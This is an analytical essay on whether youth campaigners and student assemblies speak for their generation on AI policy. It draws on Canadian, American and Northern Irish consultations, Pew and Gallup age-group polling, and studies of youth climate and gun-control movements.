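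The bill nearly failed. Ethan Liu of West Virginia had prepared a speech against it because some clauses restricted AI while others seemed to let teachers do as they liked. The organisers gave the students time to fix some of the contradictions, and Liu voted for the bill. Others still voted no, including Jadelynn Petitjean of Alabama, who called it an "unstable foundation". The open disagreement makes the consultation look less tokenistic, although headteachers asked to choose one student each will probably choose someone who enjoys this kind of event.

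Children's rights organisations have used simpler methods. Youth@CLC is a panel of 14- to 17-year-olds that advises the Children's Law Centre, a charity in Northern Ireland. In November 2026 it responded to the Northern Ireland Executive's draft AI strategy, which didn't mention children. Children's Law Centre's *Young People's Voices* (2026) draws on focus groups and surveys with panel members and a few other young people. Adult staff ran the sessions and wrote the response, which often quotes participants directly. The centre calls it a snapshot and a starting point, which seems right given that the group was small and already interested in young people's rights.

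Generation Unlimited, a partnership that UNICEF launched to help young people into education and work, has published an international statement in the name of children and young people. Its summary, *Statement from Children and Young People*, calls them "informed participants, protected contributors, and empowered beneficiaries", which sounds more like a committee's wording than a teenager's. The summary omits how many people contributed and how the partnership chose them, so the statement is hard to place on either ladder.

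### What they asked for

The Boston students proposed strict rules for using AI in schoolwork. Their bill, reproduced in Day of AI's *Student Senate STUDENT FIRST Act* (2026), has 53 provisions. It would ban students from using AI to write, in graded tests, or for artistic assignments. They could use it to edit or brainstorm only after eighth grade, at about 14. A teacher who suspected cheating could make a student defend the work aloud. If parents used AI to help with graded work without the teacher's permission, the school could suspend or expel the child.

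The bill also protects students. Students suspected of cheating could appeal and would have their cases reviewed by two school officials, because detection software makes mistakes. High-school students could refuse to use AI and get a different assignment. Teachers would have to publish their rules each semester and be as open about their own use of AI as they expect students to be.

Older students reached some of the same conclusions but set looser limits. *Participatory, not Punitive* (Seki, Vijay and Kotturi, 2026) describes workshops in which eight graduate design students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, drafted rules for a course they had recently taken. They too wanted clear examples of permitted use and the same openness from teachers. They would let AI do up to half of an assignment, but found this limit hard to apply. One student said that AI had only saved time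 on a design already planned, yet the work might break the rule.

These students had firsthand experience of where rules fail. With no faculty in the room, one admitted to using ChatGPT for 80 to 90% of some assignments. The course required students to cite their AI use by handing in chat logs, but this student hadn't dared to because the logs would have shown how little of the work was their own. The group proposed replacing the logs with a summary of two or three sentences, which would be less embarrassing to write but much easier to fake.

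In Northern Ireland, some teenagers wanted less AI. One used it to get homework "over and done with" and complained that schools were promoting it without discussing the harm. Another had stopped using it out of respect for the arts. A third blamed failing services, saying people turn to AI when doctors are hard to reach. Regulating chatbots would not fix a shortage of doctors, so the Children's Law Centre asks for investment in public services as well as a role for children in decisions.

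Young people in different countries worry about emotional dependence on chatbots. The Toronto forum said it could deepen isolation and harm mental health, and Generation Unlimited's statement includes a similar concern. The Toronto forum wanted companies to let users make a bot less chatty and responsive, while the Boston bill would require a school's chatbot to refuse any request for emotional support or life advice, and possibly alert staff.

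That clause caused one of the weekend's most heated debates. Several students feared that a chatbot might expose a classmate who had confided in it about sexuality. Dylan Dornack of Iowa answered that an alert "could be lifesaving" for someone with suicidal thoughts. Both were right. Under the final wording, the software's action "may include" alerting officials, which leaves schools with the hardest choice, whether to send an alert. The clause could also stop a lonely student from asking a school chatbot for ordinary advice.

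Members of the Halifax forum warned that age checks put private data at risk and that bans could push young people onto more dangerous sites, but they still voted for a national system to restrict access to generative AI. The system would use anonymous digital tokens so that a company could confirm a user's age without learning who the user was. Critics of the GUARD Act raise the same privacy concerns, and the tokens are a serious attempt to address them, though it is uncertain whether anyone can build such a system.

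None of the 17 Canadian recommendations is about jobs. The Boston bill bars schools from using AI to hire teachers but does not cover the students' own careers. The graduate students wanted courses to teach the AI skills that employers now expect, although one pointed out that some government employers forbid AI. The environment gets only slightly more attention than jobs. The Boston bill lists it as one topic for lessons on AI. The Northern Irish submission has a whole chapter on it, and one respondent had given up AI because of the water that data centres use.

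### Who chose the questions

The Canadian forums, the Boston students and the design class together produced 80 recommendations and rules, none of which mentions catastrophic risk. The closest is the Toronto forum's call for an independent government body to enforce AI safety standards and evaluate AI systems, which could cover dangerous frontier models if Parliament chose to include them.

Organisers set the subjects of these consultations, so the recommendations don't show that young people aren't worried about extinction. The Boston students were there to write rules for schools, and the design students to write rules for a course. Gen(Z)AI's organisers, Hayes and colleagues, assigned a subject to each city. They argue that debates about frontier models and catastrophic risk have drawn policymakers towards "speculative futures" and away from systems already in use, so an assembly they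 designed was unlikely to focus on extinction.

Even the more open exercises limited the topics. The design students could add subjects to a list of 24, but only one did. The focus groups in Northern Ireland followed the themes of the government's draft, but they opened with a general question about AI's benefits and risks. In that part, the Children's Law Centre reports, participants worried about the environment, education and human creativity. This is some evidence, from a small group, that most teenagers don't think of catastrophe first.

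Young people who set their own agenda are mostly campaigners, and they often include catastrophic risk, as Encode's AI 2030 and the October 2026 platform both do. But people join such groups partly because they already care about that risk. An assembly chosen by lottery, given an open question and briefed by people who disagree about the danger, would be a much better test of whether young people in general would raise it. Opinion polls reach more people but don't give them three days to consider the question.

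Gen(Z)AI's participants made a form of the generational argument. They worried less about their own futures than about younger siblings who might come to trust chatbots more than friends. In Vancouver, several said they had "given up on data privacy" by the age of 14. They doubted that an AI system could forget what a child had told it. Sharing personal information with AI as a child is a good example of an early choice that is hard to reverse, and the example doesn't depend on a forecast of superintelligence.

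### From Halifax to Parliament

On 30 April 2026 the Canadians took their 17 recommendations to Ottawa, where they had 50 minutes to present them. Marc Miller, the minister for culture, and Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, then spoke on a 45-minute panel. Liam McKay-Argyriou, a student from the Vancouver forum, told SFU News that it felt "empowering" to know that decision-makers would hear them (*Canadian youth lobby Ottawa for action on AI safety and online harms*, 2026). Senator Rosemary Moodie praised the assembly in the Senate the same day and encouraged colleagues to read its report (Senate of Canada, *Senators' Statements*, 2026), but made no commitment to act on it.

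Six weeks later the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The organisers say that the assembly "impacted Canada's legislative and regulatory approaches", as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy puts it. The official summary of the bill by the Government of Canada (2026) allows a comparison:

| Gen(Z)AI's recommendation | The government's summary of Bill C-34 |
|---|---|
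| Label AI-generated content and let users hide it | Social media must label it; no mention of hiding it |
| An independent body to audit AI systems and hear complaints | A Digital Safety Commission that audits services and takes complaints |
| A regulator to enforce removal of AI-generated material that people didn't consent to | Social media must block intimate images shared without consent, including sexual deepfakes |
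| Age checks to restrict access to generative AI | Under-16s may not have social media accounts; no such limit for chatbots |
| An opt-out from AI built into search engines and social media | Not mentioned |
| Copyright over one's own face and features | Not mentioned |

The matches are weaker evidence of influence than they look, because a bill that died in January 2025, before the assembly existed, had already proposed a Digital Safety Commission and a duty to block certain content. The new commission would also be narrower than the body the Toronto forum wanted, because the new bill is mainly about harmful content and protecting children.

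Chatbots are a better case, because the earlier bill didn't cover them, Hayes and colleagues urged the government to include them, and Bill C-34 does. But Bloomberg Government's *Canada Mulls Age Restrictions on AI Chatbots and Social Media* (2026) reports that on 15 April, two weeks before the meeting in Ottawa, Miller was already "seriously" considering restrictions on young people's use of social media and chatbots. Public grief added to the pressure on the government. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes the victims of a massacre at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, as looming over the bill. The assembly may have strengthened the case for including chatbots, but the government could easily have included them without it.

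The government did nearly the opposite of what the Halifax forum proposed on age limits. The forum wanted to restrict access to generative AI and warned that keeping young people off social media might drive them somewhere worse. The bill restricts social media accounts but lets children use chatbots, with safeguards. Ministers may have had good reasons, but the official summary doesn't address the forum's warning. It credits an unnamed citizens' assembly on "democratic expression and protecting youth online", a description that fits earlier Canadian assemblies at least as well as one about AI.

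Gen(Z)AI's participants complained that governments usually ask young people for their views only after making the basic decisions. Their own experience partly supports this complaint. They controlled the wording of their recommendations, which puts the report fairly high on Hart's ladder. But they had no power over the bill, so Arnstein would probably have classed their role in it as consultation.

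The bill could still change. A parliamentary committee was holding hearings on it in early December. One witness was the law professor Michael Geist, who had also briefed the Halifax forum. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) says his opening remarks covered the ban for under-16s and how much the bill leaves to later regulations, among other topics. Griffin (2026) reports in *Des jeunes exhortent les députés à adopter le projet de loi* that young campaigners had gone to Parliament in November to ask for a stronger bill.

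### Does anyone act on the answers?

Adults aren't much better represented when governments ask for the public's views on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied three public consultations from 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on its plan for ethical AI. The United States received 326 on AI models that anyone can download, or about one for every million Americans. None of the governments advertised widely, and many of those who replied were academics, companies or other insiders.

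Aaronson and Moreno rated the three governments on a scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide. All three informed, consulted and acknowledged people, but none earned the next grade, "responsive". Colombia gave the public just over a week to comment and published its final plan six days later. The ministry said it had used the comments, but Aaronson and Moreno found the structure and content of the draft unchanged. The American report mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had affected the report.

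The verdict on Australia seems a little harsh. Its government published a reply that matched people's concerns to planned actions, and it set up an expert group to design safeguards, though the group lasted only until September 2024. Governments can also reasonably decline to change a law when only a few hundred people write in, since those people may be quite unlike everyone else. Choosing participants by lottery, as in Canada, largely removes that objection, so ignoring the result is harder to justify.

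Consultation has worked better on a small scale. The students in the design course changed it more than the Canadian assembly has visibly changed the law. Yasmine Kotturi, who taught the course, adopted their ten rules the next time she ran it, though the students didn't have complete control over them. The research team cut 40 drafts to ten and checked them against published studies. One student wanted to keep AI out of the early stages of a project so that the ideas would be the student's own, but the team cited evidence that AI can help then, and the final rules allow it for brainstorming.

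The school superintendents' association plans to send the students' bill from Boston to 10,000 school and district leaders. Brandon Boswell, a science teacher in Florida, has already added oral exams to his AI policy because of the bill, according to *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here's What It Includes* (Langreo, 2026). Gyimah Whitaker, who runs a school district in Georgia that has no AI policy, intends to use the bill to write one, though she isn't convinced that teachers need the training course it would require every two years. The bill calls for federal money but doesn't specify an amount, and Marissa Donjuan, who represented Colorado, said the students hadn't considered where the money would come from.

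A teacher can add an oral exam without Parliament's approval, and no company will lobby against it. National laws are harder to change, but governments could at least be required to respond to youth assemblies' recommendations. If these assemblies had the same standing as the Welsh future generations commissioner, Miller would have had to explain publicly why he preferred an age limit on social media to one on chatbots.

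Northern Ireland can respond more easily because Youth@CLC commented while the strategy was still a draft. The Executive can meet the most basic complaint by mentioning children in the final version. Article 12 requires more than a mention, and it would be harder to grant the young people's request for a continuing part in decisions about AI in schools and other public services.

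## Do the campaigners speak for their generation?

Young Americans have become much more worried about AI since 2024, so the campaigners are right that their generation is uneasy. But in 2026, Americans over 65 were about as worried as those under 30, and most people in every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. The campaigners reflect their generation's unease about AI better than its priorities, which are mostly about money.

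### Young and old compared

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation, publishes some of the most detailed figures by age. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of four age groups in Pew's survey of 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) does the same for a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June.

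| Percentage of US adults who... | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ever use AI chatbots (February) | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| expect AI to affect society negatively over 20 years (February) | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| expect AI to affect them personally negatively over 20 years (February) | 37 | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June) | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |
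| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (June) | 73 | 74 | 72 | 63 |

People over 65 were the most likely to be more concerned than excited, although their four-point lead over the under-30s could be chance. In February Pew also asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 61% to 65% of each age group chose "too quickly". Both results contradict a common reading of the generational argument, that the young are alarmed and the old are not.

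The under-30s are more likely than older people to expect harm from AI, partly because older people are more often unsure. Among the over-65s, 29% didn't know how AI would affect them personally, compared with 12% of the under-30s. Excluding those who were unsure, 42% of the under-30s and 39% of the over-65s expected a negative effect on themselves. The same exclusion shrinks the gap in expectations for society from 13 points to 8.

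Many people over 65 won't live through the 20 years the question covers, so the generational argument implies a wider age gap in the personal figures than there is.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, shows a wider gap on harm, with 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thinking AI does more harm than good, against 39% of all adults. But people aged 45 to 59 are more likely than the youngest group to expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, by 84% to 75%.

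Abrams (2026) notes in *The kids are right about AI* that the people who use AI most are also the most opposed to it. Pew's figures suggest that familiarity alone doesn't turn people against AI. Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use rose by 20 points among people aged 30 to 49 and by 17 points among those aged 50 to 64, but by only 11 points among the under-30s. Over the same period, concern rose by 16 points among the under-30s and 4 points among people aged 30 to 49, and it fell by 9 points among those aged 50 to 64. However, Pew slightly changed its question about use during that period, and four age groups are too few to prove much.

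### Age, birth year and events

An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, like needing reading glasses. A cohort effect stays with a birth cohort for life. A period effect occurs when an event changes people of all ages at about the same time. Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021, which helps to distinguish the three effects. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

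| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65+ | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Worry rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became famous. This looks like a period effect, because each row covers the same ages every year and would have stayed flat if worry depended only on age.

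After 2024 the age groups diverged. The share of under-30s who were worried rose from 39% to 55%, and many of them must have changed their minds, because the arrival of new 18-year-olds can't explain much of the rise. Only about a sixth of the group is replaced in two years, so even if nobody who left at 30 had been worried, 96% of the newcomers would have to be worried to produce the whole increase.

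Pew's sample for each age group is much smaller than its full sample, so any one of these figures could be off by several points. But other surveys show the same shift. In Gallup's research with Bentley University, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Fox News found in late 2025 that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years, and by 13 points among those under 30.

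Gallup also surveys Gen Z, the generation now in its teens and twenties, for the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. The 2026 survey covered 1,572 people between 24 February and 4 March, according to Boston 25 News. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reported that the share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. Gallup's *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025) reported that 47% used generative AI weekly and 41% felt anxious about it. Use has since levelled off, according to Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026).

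Something since 2024 has therefore affected the young more than their elders. One plausible explanation is their stage of life. People looking for a first job have more reason to fear a technology that may do junior work, and their fear might fade once they have secure careers. Another is a lasting distrust among people who encountered AI at school and again when they applied for work.

The data can't yet separate the effects of age, cohort and period. Six annual surveys cover too few years, and more surveys alone won't solve the problem. A person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so no statistical method can separate the three effects without an extra assumption. Later surveys would help by showing whether people who are 25 now are still as worried at 35, and whether 25-year-olds in 2036 are as worried as today's.

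If the cause is stage of life, the campaigners' "our generation" means "people our age", and supporters will drift away as they get older. If it is a cohort effect, the sceptics will become a larger part of the electorate every year. Both forecasts call for caution, because people aged 50 to 64 went from nearly the most worried group in 2023 to the least worried in 2026.

### Work, catastrophe and votes

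Concern about jobs is probably a large part of what changed. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' autumn *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects.

The institute surveyed another 2,024 young people between 30 September and 7 October 2026. This time 64% said that AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security, as The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports. The two questions differ, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean worry increased. Slightly more, 68%, saw the power of large corporations as a serious threat.

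In a survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, covered by Axios (Talev 2026, *Youth poll*), only 3% said they had lost a job to AI, and 24% said they knew someone who had. These figures probably understate the damage. If firms mainly respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors, as the payroll evidence suggests, graduates whose applications go unanswered can't know whether AI was the reason.

There is much less evidence on whether young people worry more about catastrophe than older people do. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. The summary compares Democrats with Republicans but doesn't compare age groups.

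That question also let people call as many goals important as they liked, so they didn't have to give up one for another. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half called promoting technological innovation important. A question that made people choose between safety tests and earlier products would be more useful.

Voters also seem receptive to stronger measures. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half oppose companies building superintelligent AI. The headline finding of a poll by the news site Transformer and PF Global, part of the same series as Trahan's essay, is that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Both results are for voters in general, so they don't show that young people want a slowdown more than other voters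 do.

People who think AI is moving too fast also don't necessarily want the government to slow it down. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% of adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Their confidence depends partly on who is in power. Republicans were the more sceptical party in 2024, but the change of president had made them the less sceptical one by 2026. Some people who say "too quickly" might therefore support a law in principle but not trust the agency that would enforce it.

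AI doesn't appear to be the main issue deciding how young people vote. In a Harvard poll of young people before the 2026 midterms, the top concerns among registered voters with at least an even chance of voting were the cost of living, which 91% called important, and government corruption, at 88%. AI may matter indirectly, since someone who fears losing work to it has another reason to worry about rent. But only a third of all the young people polled said they would definitely vote, which limits how much politicians need to worry about them.

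Trahan cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress, and thinks it is obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won. The polls are weaker evidence than Trahan suggests, because a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on frontier AI, and Democrats did well in 2026 for many other reasons.

### Disagreement among the young

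In its 2025 poll, Harvard asked whether advances in AI would "create more opportunities for you or take away more opportunities from you". It found that 44% expected to lose opportunities, 14% expected to gain them, 17% expected no change and 23% were unsure.

| Group aged 18–29 | AI will take away more (%) | AI will create more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 15 |
| Women | 48 | 12 |
| College students | 45 | 16 |
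| College graduates | 49 | 18 |
| People without a degree | 42 | 11 |

Pessimists outnumber optimists in every group, by about four to one among women and less than three to one among men. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) shows that women of all ages are also more pessimistic about AI than men.

Education is the closest thing to a measure of class in this poll. Graduates are the most likely to expect losses and also the most likely to expect gains, because fewer of them say they are unsure or expect no change. Among people without a degree, those who expect losses outnumber those who expect gains by nearly four to one, a higher ratio than among graduates. The poll therefore doesn't suggest that worry about AI is confined to the highly educated.

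Party makes a bigger difference than sex or education. Among young Democrats, 52% expected to lose opportunities, compared with 37% of young Republicans. AP-NORC found a larger party gap among adults of all ages on the speed of AI development, though majorities of both parties (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) agreed with the campaigners that it is too fast.

Views differ by age even within Gen Z. In the Gallup survey, 83% of Gen Z adults but 74% of school pupils thought that AI designed to complete tasks faster would probably make learning harder, Boston 25 News reports. Men and Black respondents were less worried than their peers.

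Some young people want faster development, but they are hard to count. In Pew's February survey, 2% of adults of all ages said AI was advancing too slowly. AP-NORC found 8% in September. Different response options may explain some of the gap. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%.

Enthusiasm for AI is easier to measure by age. In June, 11% of under-30s were more excited than concerned about AI, down from 25% in 2021 but still nearly three times the share among over-65s. Those who are excited don't all want AI development to speed up, but they are the most likely to. A student who hopes to use AI to start a company is as much a part of this generation as Revanur, and could reasonably object to a pause demanded in the generation's name.

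Young people outside the United States may well see AI differently. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In many countries, younger adults were more likely than older ones to be excited. "Our generation" in an American campaign should probably be read as "young Americans", especially when the campaign asks for a global authority.

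### An unrepresentative elite?

Critics can make a fairly strong case that youth leaders are unlike the people they speak for. Revanur went from Silicon Valley to Stanford, and some of the best-known student AI safety groups are at Harvard and MIT. Unpaid campaigning favours people with free time and confidence, and a teenager who works evenings in a supermarket can't easily spend a week lobbying in Sacramento. Nobody elected these leaders, and many depend on foundations for funding.

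Most of this is true of nearly every campaign and of legislatures. The objection is also weaker than it sounds, because people with an unusual education can have ordinary opinions. The leaders' distrust of AI companies is common among young people. In Gallup's research with Bentley University, only 20% of 18- to 29-year-olds trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier, and 41% didn't trust them at all. Most people who share this distrust would presumably like outside audits, although Gallup didn't report a question about audits.

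The critics have a stronger case on priorities. The October 2026 platform leaves out jobs, although nearly two-thirds of Harvard's respondents saw AI's effect on jobs as a threat to their finances. It also leaves out schools and the environment. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults that month, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults drove the rise in concern about AI's effects on both. The recent youth assemblies didn't put catastrophe on their lists, though they had little chance to.

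A campaigner might answer that unions and politicians already talk about jobs, while few people work on catastrophic risk, so a small group does more good there. That is a sensible way to choose a cause, but it is the campaigner's own judgement about what matters, and most young people had no part in making it. Encode seems to have accepted this when it stopped claiming to speak for the public.

The campaign against AI companions is closer to young people's experience. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults under 30 said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of people over 65. For companionship, the figures were 7% and 1%. Young campaigners know users of these products in a way that most senators don't. Their experience is useful evidence about how the products work, but it doesn't show how many users would want a ban.

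### When a majority isn't needed

The campaigners' best reply is that the generational argument is about young people's interests, and people can have an interest without knowing it. Lead in petrol harmed children in the 1950s, whatever they thought of it. Young people could likewise have the most at stake in AI even if most tell pollsters they care more about rent.

This reply is strongest on extinction, because almost everyone has an interest in staying alive. The polls suggest that older people are already worried enough to be useful allies.

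The reply fails when a campaigner makes a claim about what young people think. An argument about young people's interests can't support the claim in AI 2030 to represent millions of them. The group could have said instead that its proposals would benefit millions, which would need different evidence.

It also fails when campaigners ask for a seat on an official board because the young have had too little say. If most young people don't share the new member's priorities and had no part in the choice, they have hardly gained any say. A member appointed as an expert on AI policy doesn't have this problem, but the expert doesn't need to be young.

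Interests also depend partly on what people value. Two 19-year-olds can agree on the chance of a catastrophe but disagree about how much risk to accept for an earlier cure, and life tables can't show that either is wrong. A 17-year-old who finds a chatbot comforting may know something about their own interests that a campaigner doesn't. The campaigner could still be right that the chatbot is harmful, but would need evidence of how chatbots affect their users.

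## Does it help a cause that its messengers are young?

The Hindu reports that Encode took inspiration from earlier youth movements on climate and gun control, and journalists have called Revanur "the Greta Thunberg of AI". Being young clearly helped the earlier campaigners get attention. There is fairly good evidence that German climate protesters also changed votes, but much less that American gun-control protesters did. There is hardly any evidence that people find an argument more convincing because a young person makes it.

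### Children and their parents

In *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents*, Lawson and five colleagues (2019) tested whether pupils could influence adults at home. They randomly assigned middle-school science teachers on the North Carolina coast either to teach new lessons on climate change or to teach as usual. The new lessons were for children aged 10 to 14 and included an outdoor project and an interview with a parent about changes in the weather. The researchers did not teach the parents, but surveyed 292 of them at the start and end of the school year.

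Parents in both groups became more concerned about climate change, but on a 16-point scale, concern rose by 4.29 points more among those whose children had taken the lessons. Because the teachers who gave the lessons were randomly chosen, the lessons probably caused much of the difference.

The experiment has weaknesses. Five of the 26 teachers dropped out after losing teaching time to a hurricane, and four of them were in the group with the new lessons. Only 43% of households responded. The gap between the two groups was about twice as large among parents as among children, which is odd if the children were passing on their own concern.

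Lawson also reports that the lessons had the most effect on conservative parents, on fathers and on parents of daughters. This would be very useful to campaigners if true, but it is the shakiest part of the study. The paper calls all three differences statistically significant, but in its table of results the estimates are only 1.8, 1.1 and 1.4 times their standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2.

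The World Economic Forum's *Children could influence their parents views on climate change* (2019) reports that Lawson thought the findings could "empower" the school strikes then under way. But these parents were listening to their own child at home, after lessons a teacher had planned, and a teenager they don't know speaking on television may have no such effect. A similar lesson on AI companions might work well, since many teenagers know the products better than their parents do.

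### Fridays for Future

In late 2018 German pupils, most of them too young to vote, began missing school on Fridays to demand action on climate change, and the protests grew quickly in early 2019. During 2019 the share of Germans who named environmental protection as one of the country's most pressing issues rose from around 10% to almost 60%. The protests don't account for all of that rise, because Germany also had two unusually hot, dry summers in a row.

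Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, compared counties to see whether the protests affected elections. They estimated where protesters lived by combining the dates and places of nearly 4,000 protests with mobile-phone data on journeys. The Green Party's share of the vote, which had averaged 15.4%, grew by 0.76 percentage points more in counties where participation was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much counties differ).

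This could mean that places where support for green politics was already growing had more protesters and more Green voters. To check, the researchers used the weather on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike. Rain kept some people at home, and fewer people from the rainy counties joined later protests too. Rain on one day in March has no obvious effect on elections months or years later except through the protests, so a difference in votes between wet and dry counties is better evidence that the protests caused it. By this method the Greens gained 0.43 points, but the margin of error ran from almost zero to 0.85. The protests probably won the Greens some votes, but it is hard to say how many.

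The protests seem to have worked partly through parents. In a survey of 76,563 people, those living with children under 18 were more likely to say they would switch to the Greens where protests had been larger, but people without children at home were not. The data didn't show whether the parents' own children had protested, but this pattern would be hard to explain if the protesters' age made no difference. Where more people protested, local newspapers also published more about climate change, and Green members of parliament tweeted more about it.

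AI campaigners would struggle to copy this. German voters who cared about the climate had an established party to vote for, and proportional representation turned small gains into seats, whereas American voters have no AI safety party. The German protests also drew about 300,000 people on 15 March alone, a thousand times as many as PauseAI's largest protest.

Germany's Greens also lost many of their young voters. DW's *Why are young German voters abandoning the Greens?* reports that only 11% of Germans aged 16 to 24 voted for them in the 2024 European election, down 23 points from 2019. Most young people still said that climate protection was important, but by then the Greens were in government and had to answer for prices and rents. Green European Journal's *What happened to Germany's climate movement* describes how some activists began building an alliance with public transport unions,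 much as Encode turned to parents and performers.

The larger influence of Fridays for Future may come later. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* points out that the movement drew many young people into politics, some of whom already hold positions of power.

### March for Our Lives

In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Student survivors helped organise March for Our Lives, one of the largest gun-control demonstrations in American history. Within a month of the shooting, Florida's Republican legislature and governor raised the minimum age for buying a rifle from 18 to 21. The law is probably the best evidence of the students' influence, though bereaved parents also lobbied for it and it passed before the march. Congress passed no major gun law until 2022, after another school massacre.

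The effect on voting is more doubtful. In August 2018, Axios' *There is already a "Parkland effect"* reported early signs that more young people were registering to vote. CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, later found that the movement's supporters were more likely to take part in that year's election. But people who support a political movement tend to be more interested in politics anyway.

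Holbein, Kawashima-Ginsberg and Wang (2021), in *Quantifying the Effects of Protests on Voter Registration and Turnout*, compared American counties between 2017 and 2020. Counties with more gun-control rallies had youth turnout about one percentage point lower and slightly lower youth registration. The researchers don't conclude that the rallies discouraged voting, since those counties may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Climate protests were associated with modestly higher registration but no detectable change in turnout.

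In the summer of 2018 the survivors took a bus tour to 80 communities and offered to register voters at every stop. Holbein and colleagues suspect that many of the people who signed up would have registered anyway, and that the short visits left no local organisation to continue the work.

Opponents of gun control also respond to school shootings. Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue (2025) estimate in *Financial Firepower* that pro-gun political committees give certain House candidates 30.2% more after a fatal school shooting. AI safety campaigners face similar opposition from the super PAC Leading the Future.

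It is also hard to know how much of the Parkland students' influence came from their age. They had hidden from a gunman in their classrooms, and a 45-year-old teacher who had done the same would have been persuasive too. In the debate about AI, the people with the most comparable experience are probably parents whose children died after using chatbots, and most of them are middle-aged.

### The speaker and the argument

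Studies of real movements can't easily separate the effect of a speaker's age from the effect of the argument, because young activists tend to make different arguments from older ones. Experiments can separate the two by attributing the same words to people of different ages.

Ayalon and Roy (2023), in *The role of chronological age in climate change attitudes*, showed 250 Australians a statement that older people bore more of the responsibility for climate change. They attributed it to an activist whose age they randomly set at 16, 40, 61 or 72. Average motivation to fight climate change was 4.63 out of 7 when the activist was 16 and 4.31 when the activist was 72, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only about 62 people for each age, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

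In three laboratory studies, Frantz, Petersen and Lucaites (2021) showed adults identically worded environmental messages from either children or adults. They concluded that "children are not more effective spokespeople than adults" (*Novel approach to delivering pro-environmental messages significantly shifts norms and motivation*).

Ayalon and Roy also tested whether it helps to blame the old. They told 179 Israelis that many activists blamed either older or younger people for the climate crisis. Which group was blamed made no detectable difference to how worried participants were or whether they believed climate change was real. This counts a little against the angrier versions of the generational argument, in which the old have failed the young.

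Putting children into an appeal can backfire. In *What about the children?*, Wolf, Iosifyan and colleagues (2023) measured real donations to the environmental charity Friends of the Earth. People gave less when the appeal drew attention to children, partly because they found the same arguments less persuasive. Perhaps they felt the charity was manipulating them.

The best evidence that young campaigners help a cause comes from *Effectively Disenfranchised?*, a study of the American youth climate movement that included a survey experiment. It found that young people can be effective messengers, particularly when they argue about justice between generations, but that the activists often talked about climate science instead. If the same is true of AI, Revanur's age would help more in arguing about who will inherit the technology than in arguing about how to audit it. Encode's lobbyists now spend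 most of their time on the second kind of argument, for which legal training is more useful.

### Testing messages about AI

Two recent experiments compared arguments about AI directly, and extinction came last in both. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages.

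Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. People over 65 responded especially strongly to both. Those aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive to messages about existential risk than most other groups, but still ranked them fourth of six. An appeal to protect children may therefore work better on people over 65 than on young people.

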